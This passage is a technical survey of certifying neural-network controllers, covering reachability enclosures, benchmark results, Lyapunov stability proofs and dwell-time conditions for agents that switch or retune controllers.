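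*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that the enclosures contain every reachable state. The first enclosure contains every starting state. If one enclosure contains every reachable state, so does the next, because steps 2 and 3 never leave a state out. The method returns either "proven" or "unknown", and "unknown" can mean that the plant is unsafe or only that the enclosure was too loose. Many tools therefore also run simulations to look for a real violation.

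The cart's parking rule, with its limits of ±5 m/s², happens to be a very small neural network. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is an artificial neuron that outputs relu(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Let z = d − 1 − 2v, the command that the parking rule gives when c = 2. Then

u = relu(z + 5) − relu(z − 5) − 5

equals z as long as z is between −5 and 5, and stops at the nearer limit beyond that.

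Suppose this network updates its command every half second, and the cart starts 5 to 6 m from the wall at 0 to 1 m/s. Half a second later,

d_next = d − 0.5v − 0.125u,  v_next = v + 0.5u

The simplest way to bound these is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. At the start, u is between 2 and 5, so interval arithmetic gives a next speed between 1 and 3.5 m/s. The true range is 2 to 2.5 m/s, because substituting u = d − 1 − 2v gives v_next = 0.5d − 0.5, which doesn't depend on the starting speed. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it combines the fastest start with the largest command, even though a cart that starts faster gets a smaller command.

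The error grows with every step. The table gives the computed distance to the wall in metres. The method in the middle column uses exact formulas within each step but puts the result back into a box before the next one. The method in the last column keeps the dependence on the starting state throughout, which gives the true range here.

| Time | Interval arithmetic | Box after each step | Dependence kept |
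|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.88 to 5.75 | 4.25 to 5.38 | 4.25 to 5.38 |
| 1 s | 1.78 to 5.77 | 3.22 to 4.33 | 3.34 to 4.20 |
| 1.5 s | −1.52 to 7.16 | 2.39 to 3.51 | 2.64 to 3.26 |

After 1.5 s, the interval enclosure extends 1.5 m past the wall, so the answer is "unknown" even though the cart is actually at least 2.6 m from the wall.

### Keeping track of dependencies

Interval arithmetic makes the same mistake inside the network. If x is between −1 and 1, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0. But each term on its own is between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic returns −1 to 1.

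One remedy is to write every quantity in terms of shared variables. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …, with every aᵢ between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and each g is a fixed vector. The cart's starting set is d = 5.5 + 0.5a₁ and v = 0.5 + 0.5a₂. Half a second later, it is d = 4.8125 + 0.4375a₁ − 0.125a₂ and v = 2.25 + 0.25a₁. Since a₁ appears in both formulas, the zonotope records that the faster carts tend to be farther from the wall, which a box can't do.

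Zonotopes are exact for linear equations, but the equations of a pendulum or an aircraft contain nonlinear terms such as sines and products of variables. A Taylor model approximates these with a polynomial and adds an interval that covers the polynomial's error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how to find a valid interval. The method starts with a trial interval, passes it through the equations of motion, and checks whether the resulting error fits inside it. If it doesn't, the method tries a larger interval.

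A ReLU is a problem only if its input can have either sign. If the input x is between L and H, with L negative and H positive, two straight lines enclose the unit's output:

αx ≤ relu(x) ≤ H(x − L)/(H − L), for any α from 0 to 1

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine such lines across a network. The calculation works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the number that multiplies it, until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs. This takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

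For relu(x) − relu(x), with the two terms as separate units, the lines give −0.5 to 0.5 if α is ½, which is half the width of the interval result. If α is 0, they give −1 to 1, the same as the interval result. In the cart's network, neither unit's input changes sign for this starting set, so the linear bounds are exact. If the cart could start up to 8 m away, the second unit would be on for some starts and off for others. The tightest pair of parallel bounding lines would then be 1.2 apart, so the bounds would leave the command uncertain by 1.2 m/s² even for a known starting state.

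Dependencies can also be lost at the interface between the network and the plant. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early closed-loop methods often had significant over-approximation errors. According to Shen and Chou, similar tools convert the plant's Taylor model to intervals before bounding the network. Their tool, DiffReach, instead passes a linear formula between the plant and the network.

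Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the centre of the set, and Xie and Alanwar prove that for some functions, raising the degree doesn't help once the set exceeds a certain width. For a sigmoid, a smooth switch between two values, this width shrinks as the switch gets sharper. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the whole set, don't have this limit. In one closed loop with a sigmoid, the Taylor enclosure blew up after about 20 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev enclosure lasted all 100. The practical gain is smaller than one might expect from the theorem. At the same moderate degree, Chebyshev polynomials allowed starting sets at most 67 per cent wider than Taylor polynomials did, and they gave no improvement for a ReLU controller.

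### Splitting the starting set

The other remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and analyse each separately. Cutting the range of x at 0 makes the linear bounds for relu(x) − relu(x) exact, because neither unit's input changes sign within a piece. Interval arithmetic would need 200 equal pieces to bound the result within ±0.01.

Branch and bound automates the cutting. It computes a bound for the whole set, discards any piece whose bound proves the property, halves the rest, and repeats. A common rule in Li and colleagues' tool is to halve the range of the variable with the largest product of range width and coefficient in the linear bound. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at once, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 12 variables, halving each range gives 4,096 pieces, and cutting each range into ten gives a trillion.

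Shen and Chou found in one test that splitting into eight pieces cut the volume of the enclosure from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the run time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On a simulated arm with ten joints, splitting into 512 pieces narrowed the computed range of the hand's horizontal position only from 0.84 to 0.74, while 100,000 simulations covered a range of 0.48. When they made the time horizon for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) up to five times as long, 42 per cent of the enclosures grew to infinite size. Splitting reduced this to 24 per cent.

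It may take less effort to train a network that is easy to verify. DiffReach can add the size of the enclosure to the training loss, which gave much tighter enclosures with only slightly worse performance.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of verification tools, and one of its categories covers plants with neural controllers. The 2026 report, published in July, describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks. The plants have 2 to 12 state variables, and the horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The table shows a selection.

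| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | All four proved it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach took 135 s, CORA 412 s |
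| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | CORA took 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The two navigation networks are the same size and steer the same robot past the same obstacle. CORA took about 180 times as long on the network with standard training as on the other. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the network with standard training, but only 25 for the other.

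For ten of the benchmarks, at least one tool settled every case that the tools attempted. Some of the answers were negative. For instance, three tools found violations by the airplane's controller, and a double-pendulum controller labelled "more robust" failed its specification.

The two unsolved benchmarks are docking and a cart that has to balance a pole. CORA proved the pole-balancing controller safe only after each of the four variables' starting ranges was cut to 40 per cent, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original volume. That controller acts every 0.02 s, so a proof of safety for ten seconds covers 500 decisions, and each one can loosen the enclosure of reachable states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty, because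 in one corner the spacecraft starts within 2 per cent of the limit. JuliaReach did prove a version with half the starting speeds.

A tool that can't prove safety for the full starting set may still succeed on a tiny part of it. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe only when the ranges of six starting variables were a hundredth of their original width, which shrinks the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume.

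The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported results for five tools that year. Four of them returned in 2026, and their proved, refuted and unknown cases were essentially the same. The fifth, NNV, had settled no case that the others couldn't. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach's time falling from 40 to 14 minutes on a double pendulum and from 232 to 66 seconds on another benchmark. Most of the cases were already settled, which left little room for improvement, but the tools also made little progress on the two hard ones.

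Verification has also handled larger plants than those in the competition. DiffReach took about 0.2 seconds to bound two seconds of motion for six coupled quadrotors, which have 72 state variables in total. Its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from dense simulation.

### The distance to vision-language-action models

The quadrotor's network has about 9,300 parameters. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam, 2026) reports that most recent vision-language-action models have 3 to 7 billion, though a newer group has fewer than one billion. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes one with 552 billion. A model with 3 billion parameters is over 300,000 times as large as the quadrotor's network.

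A network's size may be less of an obstacle than its repeated use in a loop. Tools can bound much larger networks than these in isolation, but in a loop the network has to be analysed at every step, starting from the enclosure computed at the step before. The bottom network of the Helix 02 humanoid is relatively small, but a five-second proof would have to cover 5,000 of its commands. Camera input is a further obstacle, because even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, whereas the quadrotor's network reads at most 12. As *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out, closed-loop verification needs every component in the loop to be analysable, including the camera.

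### What a successful proof covers

The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front starts 79 to 100 m ahead at about 32 m/s and the controlled car starts at about 30 m/s. The car in front then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². The proof shows that the gap stays above a safe distance, about 52 m at 30 m/s, for the next five seconds. It doesn't cover later times, harder braking, or smaller starting gaps, such as 60 m.

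Such a proof also holds only for the modelled plant, and small changes to the model can change the result. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network updates its command every 0.05 s, and three tools proved that the pendulum meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and with that one change it found a violation. Shen and Chou say that when they use a learned model of the plant, their guarantees apply to that model, and they suggest adding measured bounds on its error.

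A tool can account for disturbances by enlarging the enclosure at every step. The simple car's model includes an unknown acceleration, but only up to 0.0001, far less than a slight slope would cause.

A proof for a limited time can sometimes extend to unlimited time. One step of the calculation shows that any cart 0.5 to 1.5 m from the wall, moving at no more than 0.25 m/s either way, is within these limits again half a second later and can't reach the wall in between. The same reasoning applies to every following half second, so the cart never reaches the wall. Carts from the original starting set all come within these limits in at most 4.5 s, so nine steps and this one extra check prove that they never crash, although proving stability requires other methods.

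### Using a verified range in a larger stack

Suppose a vision-language-action model chooses where the cart should park, and the two-unit network drives it there. Nobody can verify the large model, but the calculation can treat the parking spot as one more unknown. From the same starting set, the network brings the cart to any spot between 1 and 3 m from the wall without overshooting. A one-line check that rejects targets outside that range, such as a spot behind the wall, is therefore enough to keep the large model from causing a crash, though it may still choose a poor spot within the range.

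A monitor can also use the starting set to decide when the network may control the plant. Engineers can divide the plant's operating range into boxes in advance, run the calculation on each, and let the network take control only from boxes where the answer is "proven", leaving all other states to a backup controller. The calculation has to treat unrecoverable states as unsafe, as well as collisions, so that the backup can still take over safely when the proven time runs out. The cart passes this stricter test because it never exceeds 2.5 m/s, and at that speed it can stop in 0.625 m and is still more than 4 m from the wall.

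A planner can also use enclosures while the plant is running. Shen and Chou's planner computes one for each candidate sequence of actions and penalises sequences whose enclosure is unsafe or too large. They used it on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Because the planner only penalises unsafe sequences, it could still choose one if every alternative scored worse. A control system that relies on the enclosure for safety would need to reject such sequences outright.

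The cart's proof assumes that the parking spot stays fixed. If the large model picks a new spot while the cart is moving, the cart's current state has to be in a verified starting set for that spot. Otherwise, the stack should keep the old spot or hand over to the backup.

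## Proving that a neural controller is stable

The reachability proof shows that the cart never hits the wall, but not that it comes to rest at its parking spot. Proving convergence usually takes a Lyapunov function, such as the energy V for the parking rule. For a neural controller, engineers often train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function and then run a verifier on the pair. They can instead build the controller so that it can't destabilise the plant, whatever its weights.

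### Convergence and bounded error

Take a plant with a single state variable x and a target of 0, and write x⁺ for the state one step later:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

With no control, the plant moves 20 per cent further from its target at every step. Suppose a network has learned to command roughly −0.7x, with an error e(x) that depends on the state. Substituting u = −0.7x + e(x) gives

x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x)

If the error is at most a tenth of the deviation, so that |e(x)| ≤ 0.1|x|, then the deviation at the next step satisfies |x⁺| ≤ 0.6|x|. The Lyapunov function V = x² therefore shrinks to at most 36 per cent of its value at each step, so the state converges to the target.

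If engineers know only that the error is at most 0.1, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1. Any excess of |x| over 0.2 at least halves at each step, so the state settles within 0.2 of the target. It may get no closer, because with a constant error of 0.1 it settles at 0.2.

A trained network rarely outputs exactly the right command at the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, point out that the controllers from two earlier methods didn't hold the plant at the target, so the claimed convergence proofs were unsound. The remedy is to subtract the network's output at the target, which makes the command there correct by construction.

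Even then, convergence is hard to verify close to the target, because the decrease in V shrinks to zero there. At x = 0.001, x² has to fall by only 0.00000064, and a slightly loose bound hides a change that small. Many verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. The result is usually called practical stability, meaning that the plant gets close to the target and stays close. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method that checks the conditions at every state in the verified region, including those near the target.

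### The decrease condition and the region it covers

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the plant converges to its target. Li and colleagues, in their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, show how to certify part of it. Let g(x) be the next state under the neural controller, and let V be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The verifier has to prove, for every state x in a chosen box B, that

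V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B

The number κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step, and ρ sets the size of the certified region, the set of states in B where V is below ρ. If the plant starts in this region, its next state is still in B and has a lower V, so it is in the region too. The region is therefore invariant, and V falls towards zero.

Decreasing energy alone doesn't keep the cart in the box. The weakly damped cart left it by hitting the wall while its energy V = ½v² + ½e² was falling. But if V starts below ½, the cart always stays less than 1 m from its parking spot, so it can't reach the wall.

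Limits on the command also limit the region of attraction. If the scalar plant's command can't exceed 1 in either direction, the strongest correction at x = 5 gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the state doesn't move. If the state starts further from zero, it grows without bound under any controller. The rule u = −0.7x, cut off at ±1, converges from every state between −5 and 5, but a verifier that checked only the states between −3 and 3 would certify only those.

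When there are disturbances, the condition on V must be weaker, because V may rise near the target. If a disturbance adds at most ν to V in one step, the plant stays in the certified region as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. For the scalar plant with V = |x|, κ is 0.5 and ν is 0.1, so ν/κ is 0.2, the same limit as before.

### Training the controller and the Lyapunov function together

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a procedure with four steps:

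1. Train the controller to imitate a classical linear one. If both networks start from random weights, training often fails, because the untrained controller may make the plant unstable.
2. Train the Lyapunov network for that controller. The loss at each sampled state is max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ), which is zero once V falls by at least the margin δ.
3. Train both networks together. A search starts from random states and follows the gradient towards larger violations, and the training set grows by every counterexample it finds.
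4. Run the verifier. If it finds a violation, add that state to the training set and return to step 3.

The verifier divides the region into cells and computes an upper bound on V(x⁺) − V(x) in each. A negative bound proves that V decreases over the next step from every state in the cell. After a successful proof, the algorithm enlarges the certified region without retraining by verifying successive rings around it until a proof fails.

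A Lyapunov network can be designed so that the verifier has less to check. One type computes V as half the squared distance between a network's output at x and its output at the target. The network always gives different outputs for different states, so V is positive away from the target and the verifier only has to check that V decreases. On a simulated pendulum, this type certified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for an ordinary quadratic function. On a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic function certified the larger area, 56 compared with 24. A neural Lyapunov function is therefore not always worth using, even for plants with two state variables.

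Searching for counterexamples removes violations at individual states, but the verifier's bounds can remain too loose for a proof. Certified training therefore includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the box into pieces, trains on the bound for each piece, and keeps splitting the pieces that fail. The verifier then starts from these pieces instead of the whole box.

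### How large a region verifiers can certify

The table shows results from Shi and colleagues, all for simulated plants. The volumes are products of positions, angles and speeds, so they can't be compared across plants. The last column, calculated from the published volumes, gives the share of the search box that the certified region fills.

| Plant | Variables | Verification time | Certified volume | Share of box |
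|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1.8 s | 505.4 | 88% |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 3.0 s | 20.79 | 58% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 2.7 s | 1.35 | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | 16 s | 46.95 | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 49 s | 54.39 | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor in a plane, state estimated | 8 | 0.8 h | 0.0000011 | 0.1% |

For the six-variable quadrotor, the best earlier method took 1.1 hours to certify a region one-sixteenth as large. The eight-variable version includes the errors of a state estimator, because the controller can't measure the full state. During its training, the number of pieces grew from 44,032 to 20 million, and the verifier then examined another 2.7 billion. When the verifier started from the whole box, it hadn't finished after 12 hours.

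Some of the decline in the last column is due to geometry. A ball that touches every side of its box fills 79 per cent of it in two dimensions, 8 per cent in six and 1.6 per cent in eight. The certified shares for six and eight variables are well below those figures.

A cart with a pole was one of the two benchmarks the reachability tools couldn't settle, whereas here the proof took under three seconds. This controller is a different one and was trained to be easy to verify, but the type of proof matters too. Reachability analysis has to follow the controller through one decision after another, while the Lyapunov condition concerns a single step from each state and, once proved, holds for all time.

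Shi and colleagues work in discrete time. Verification is harder in continuous time because the verifier has to bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's motion. Li and colleagues use a two-stage method for continuous time. The first stage trains V to stay below 1 inside the region of attraction and approach 1 at the edge, using training states from both sides of that edge. The second stage removes counterexamples.

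For the cart with a pole, this method certified a region about 330 times as large as certified training did, but verification took 21 hours. For plants with two variables, verification took about 4 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver that earlier work relied on, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours.

In an ablation on the same cart, controllers trained with only the first stage passed every test on simulated trajectories, but none passed formal verification. Training only on counterexamples produced no working controllers. Controllers trained with the full method passed both the simulation tests and formal verification every time.

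The evidence gets weaker as the number of variables grows. For a quadrotor with six variables, 58 hours of computation proved that the quadrotor never leaves a certain region, but not that it converges. For a quadrotor with 12 variables, more than a million simulated flights all converged, which puts the failure rate below about three in a million for starting states drawn in the same way. But a longer search could still often find states where V failed to decrease, so this V doesn't prove that the controller is stable, though it may well be.

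The certified region can also be smaller than the true one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller that levitates an iron ball, and found that V decreased in a larger region than the proof covered.

### Building stability in

The other approach starts from a classical controller that already stabilises the plant and adds a learned correction r. For the scalar plant, u = −0.7x + r, so x⁺ = 0.5x + r. Training the correction with reinforcement learning is called residual reinforcement learning. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who use this method generally don't enforce stability. For example, if the network learns r = 0.6x, the plant follows x⁺ = 1.1x and diverges.

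Limiting the size of the network's correction, as in the cart example, prevents this. If r never exceeds 0.1 in size, the state settles within 0.2 of the target, by the same calculation as for the error e(x). If the limit is instead 0.1|x|, which shrinks with the deviation, the state converges to the target. However, a correction this small may not improve performance much. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) uses a related design, which projects the learned input onto a set of allowed inputs before adding it to the stabilised loop.

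The Youla parametrisation, which dates from the 1970s, allows much larger corrections by changing the network's input. Let w be a disturbance, such as a gust, so that x⁺ = 0.5x + r + w. A model of the plant predicts 0.5x + r, and the network receives only the prediction error, which is the measured state minus the prediction. If the model is exact, this error equals w regardless of the network's output. The output therefore never affects the network's input, so there is no feedback loop through the network that could become unstable.

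Suppose the correction is a fixed multiple q of the latest surprise. The plant stays stable even with q = 100. A gust would cause a huge correction, but once the gusts stop, so do the surprises and corrections, and x halves at every step. The network can be far more complicated than multiplication by q and can have memory, as long as it is itself stable.

Barbara and colleagues prove that for a linear plant with an exact model, every stable network of this kind gives a stable loop, and every controller that stabilises the plant can be written in this form. "Stable" here includes contraction, meaning that trajectories with the same inputs converge to each other. They argue that contraction suits learned controllers better than convergence to one fixed target, because these controllers must work in many conditions, including some that training didn't cover.

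*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) proves a similar result for nonlinear plants that are already stable and whose full state the controller can measure. The paper uses recurrent equilibrium networks, which have memory and can be set up to be stable for every choice of weights. Ordinary gradient descent can then optimise any cost, and the loop is stable at every point in training.

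The full guarantee doesn't always hold for nonlinear plants with an estimated state. Barbara and colleagues give an example with one state variable in which the plant, the estimator and the network are each contracting. Under a constant disturbance, motions from two starting states never converged, because the estimator's error then depended on the network's output, which restored the feedback loop. The deviation stayed bounded, and they prove that it always does under their assumptions.

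A controller that is stable by construction can still drive a cart into a wall if its correction is too large. The original performance boosting framework isn't designed to enforce limits on the state and the command, so *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds them during training.

### What model error does to the guarantee

Suppose the scalar plant follows x⁺ = 1.3x + u, while the model uses 1.2. Under the classical controller, the plant then follows x⁺ = 0.6x + r + w, which is still stable. But the surprise becomes 0.1x + w, so it depends on the state, which depends on the network's earlier outputs. The loop is stable only if q is below 4, and with q = 5 the deviation grows by about 7 per cent per step.

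A small-gain condition restores the guarantee by limiting how strongly the network can react. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify the size of its input. Furieri and colleagues prove that the loop is stable if

network gain < 1 / (γ_Δ(γ_F + 1))

where γ_Δ is the gain of the model error and γ_F is the gain of the real plant under its classical controller. In the example, γ_Δ is 0.1 and γ_F is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the network's gain must be below 2.86. That is stricter than the true limit of 4. The difference comes from the "+ 1", which allows for errors in how the plant responds to commands, and this example has none.

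As the model improves, the permitted gain rises without limit. A small-gain condition is less useful for a network that reads the state directly, because the scalar plant would need a network gain below 0.5 even with a perfect model. Barbara and colleagues refine the condition with filters, which can restrict the network more at some frequencies than at others.

A verifier can also allow for model error by checking a range of plants. *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a controller that provably keeps a planar Segway in a chosen region even if every model parameter is off by up to 2 per cent. Each uncertain parameter makes verification harder, whereas the small-gain condition needs only a single bound on the whole error. Both guarantees fail if the error is larger than assumed.

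### Assumptions, scale and performance

Verifying a trained controller requires knowing the plant's equations and keeping the network small. The controllers of Ledesma Martin and Pauli have 177 parameters each, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested their method only on plants with few variables. Building stability into the controller's design avoids the search over states, so neither the size of the network nor the number of variables makes the final step of the proof harder. The difficulty is instead in designing the classical controller, which must already stabilise the plant. For a humanoid, finding one and proving that it works could be as hard as verifying a network.

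It is less clear how much a stability guarantee reduces performance. The verification experiments measure certified regions and computing time, not how quickly or efficiently the plant reaches its target. With an exact model, the Youla approach sacrifices no performance in principle, because its family of controllers includes every stabilising one, though any particular network can represent only some of them. With an inexact model, the limit on the gain rules out some good controllers. According to Furieri and colleagues, the resulting loss in the best achievable performance is known only for linear plants with quadratic costs.

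For a large pretrained model, such as a vision-language-action model, limited authority is the most practical of these options. It puts a hard limit on the model's correction, which works for any model but guarantees only a bounded error. The Youla approach needs a network that is stable by design, and a limit on the network's gain if the plant model is inexact, which are requirements that pretrained models aren't built to meet.

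Evidence from real machines is scarce. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) notes that nonlinear versions of the Youla approach have never been used extensively on real systems. The best hardware results come from Jimenez Rodriguez's experiments with a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopping robot, both of which have fewer motors than ways to move. A network takes as input the part of the motion that the motors can't control directly and sets targets for the part they can. A theorem shows that if the remaining motion is stable when the robot meets these targets, the whole robot is stable.

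The hopping robot made more than 3,000 hops over stairs, ramps and narrow bridges, and it recovered from disturbances. This kind of training penalises violations of the stability conditions only at sampled states, but the theorem applies only if the conditions also hold at the states in between. Unless those states are checked, the evidence that the robot is stable is experimental.

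## Stability when an agent retunes or switches controllers

The proofs in the previous section apply to a fixed controller. An agent may retune the controller's gains or switch to another controller while the plant is running. Even if every available controller is stable, these changes can make the plant unstable.

### How switching can destabilise a plant

Suppose the cart has two parking rules, both with weak damping:

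- gentle: u = e − 0.2v
- firm: u = 4e − 0.2v

If we ignore the wall, either rule alone brings the cart to rest at its spot. Each swing past the spot is 27 per cent shorter than the last under the gentle rule and 15 per cent shorter under the firm one.

An agent might use the firm rule while the cart approaches the spot, to get there sooner, and the gentle rule while it moves away, to avoid harsh braking. But the firm rule gives the cart more speed on the way in than the gentle rule can remove over the same distance, so each swing is 59 per cent longer than the last. A cart released 0.3 m short of the spot swings 0.48 m past it, then 0.76 m past it on the way back, and hits the wall on the next swing. Eslami and Yu warn about this kind of agent, which always picks the controller that looks best at the moment.

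If the agent changes only the damping c in u = e − cv, say between 0.2 and 2, the cart still settles however often c changes, because the energy V = ½v² + ½e² never rises under any of these settings. The gentle and firm rules have no such function in common.

### Average dwell time

When controllers don't share a Lyapunov function, each controller p needs its own, V_p. Suppose that

V_p′ ≤ −γV_p while controller p is running, and V_p ≤ νV_q at every state, for any two controllers p and q

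The number γ is the decay rate. At a switch the plant's state doesn't jump, but the function that measures its energy changes, so the measured energy can rise by a factor of up to ν. After a time T with N switches,

V(T) ≤ ν^N e^(−γT) V(0)

If switches are on average at least τ seconds apart, N is at most N₀ + T/τ, where N₀ allows for an occasional burst. Substituting this gives

V(T) ≤ ν^(N₀) e^(−(γ − ln ν/τ)T) V(0)

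which shrinks to zero if τ > ln ν/γ. The time τ is the average dwell time. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), proved that any family of stable linear controllers like these is stable together if the average dwell time is long enough, and that bounded disturbances then cause only bounded deviations.

For the cart, each rule has the function V = (v − 0.1e)² + (k − 0.01)e², with k = 1 for the gentle rule and k = 4 for the firm one. Under its own rule, each function decays at exactly 0.2 per second. The firm rule's function is at most 4.03 times the gentle rule's, so the cart is stable if τ > ln 4.03/0.2, or about 7 seconds. The agent above switched every 1.1 seconds on average, too often to meet this condition.

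A dwell time of seven seconds is enough, but the cart may need less. Doubling the gentle rule's function doesn't change the cart, but it lowers ν to about 2 and the required dwell time to 3.5 seconds. Because the calculated dwell time depends on the functions chosen, γ and ν must come from the same functions.

### The stability budget

Eslami and Yu add retuning and delay to this condition. Retuning can raise V even when the plant's state doesn't change, because V also depends on the gains. If the gains change at a rate of at most ρ, this slows the decay by at most Lρ, where L measures how sensitive V is to them. Acting on measurements that are D seconds old slows it by at most βD. The plant is stable if

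γ > Lρ + βD + (ln ν)/τ

This is called a stability budget because retuning, delay and switching all use up the same decay rate, so an agent that retunes faster has to switch less often. The full version adds two terms, for how fast the agent revises its goals and design and for how often it rearranges the control system's components.

Their example is a plant with two state variables and two controllers. They set γ = 0.609, L = 0.8, β = 2.5 and ν = 2.2, and simulate two cases.

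| | Stable case | Amount used | Unstable case | Amount used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retuning rate | 0.15 | 0.120 | 3.5 | 2.800 |
| Delay | 0.03 s | 0.075 | 0.20 s | 0.500 |
| Average dwell time | 4 s | 0.197 | 0.4 s | 1.971 |
| Margin left from 0.609 | | +0.217 | | −4.662 |

The plant converged in the first case and diverged in the second. The second case exceeds the budget by so much that it is little help in locating the boundary. Retuning also can't have contributed to the divergence, because the retuned parameter doesn't appear in the plant's equation of motion as printed.

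A language model that rewrites a gain once a minute changes it in a jump, so no finite rate ρ describes the change. Engineers can move the gain gradually to its new value or count each rewrite as a switch. For linear plants, *Unified stability criteria for perturbed LTV systems with unstable instantaneous dynamics* (2021) offers the option of limiting the total change over an interval instead of the rate of change. The plant may then pass through settings that would be unstable if they lasted.

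### Making the agent wait

Eslami and Yu enforce a dwell time with hysteresis, a gap between the thresholds for switching in each direction. The agent computes a score from the current state. It switches to controller 1 when the score reaches h, switches to controller 2 when the score falls to −h, and otherwise keeps the current controller. The score must change by at least 2h between switches, so if it changes by at most M per second, switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart.

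With the retuning rate of the stable case and no delay, the dwell time must exceed ln 2.2/(0.609 − 0.120) = 1.61 seconds. If the score changes by at most 0.5 per second, h must therefore exceed 0.40.

The limit M exists only if the score varies smoothly with the state and the state stays within a bounded region. An unstable plant would leave any bounded region, so engineers have to establish the bound separately. A language model's ranking of the controllers may also flip between two calls because of a small change in its prompt, and then M does not exist.

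Enforcing a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time, can keep the system stable whichever controllers the agent prefers. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) does this with a filter after the learning algorithm that keeps each controller in place for at least τ time steps. Suppose that under every controller a deviation is at most κrᵗ times its original size after t steps, where κ allows for an initial overshoot and r is below 1. The state then stays bounded if τ > ln κ/ln(1/r). With κ = 3 and r = 0.9, 11 steps are enough. A delivery robot's Simplex backup used a dwell time of this kind when it kept control for 12.45 seconds.

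Hespanha and Morse point out that if a controller doesn't suit a nonlinear plant, the plant's state can grow to infinity before a fixed dwell time ends. Their alternative keeps a running score of each controller's model's prediction errors and switches only when another controller's score is lower than the current one's by a chosen factor. Two switches can then occur close together, but switching is still slow on average, even with noisy measurements. The algorithm in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) instead makes the interval between switches long enough to detect a destabilising controller. It finds the matching controller among N candidates in on the order of N log² N steps, while an earlier version needed on the order of N².

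*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) describes a method for updating neural controllers. The method limits the gain of each new network and when it may replace the old one, so the loop stays stable after any number of updates. The new network doesn't have to be optimal, so the optimiser can stop early if time runs out.

### Do the theorems and numbers hold up?

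Eslami and Yu's first theorem covers retuning and switching without delay. It holds under its assumptions that every allowed setting of the gains is stable with decay rate γ and that the gains stay in a bounded range. The proof is the dwell-time calculation with γ − Lρ in place of γ.

The paper's second theorem, which supports the full budget, has assumptions that contradict each other unless the gains and design variables are all frozen at zero. The theorem combines the plant's state, the agent's memory, the gains and the design variables into one vector, and requires V to be at least some fixed multiple of that vector's squared norm. It also requires V to decay towards zero while the gains and design variables are frozen. If a gain is frozen at 2, V can never fall below four times that multiple, so it can't approach zero.

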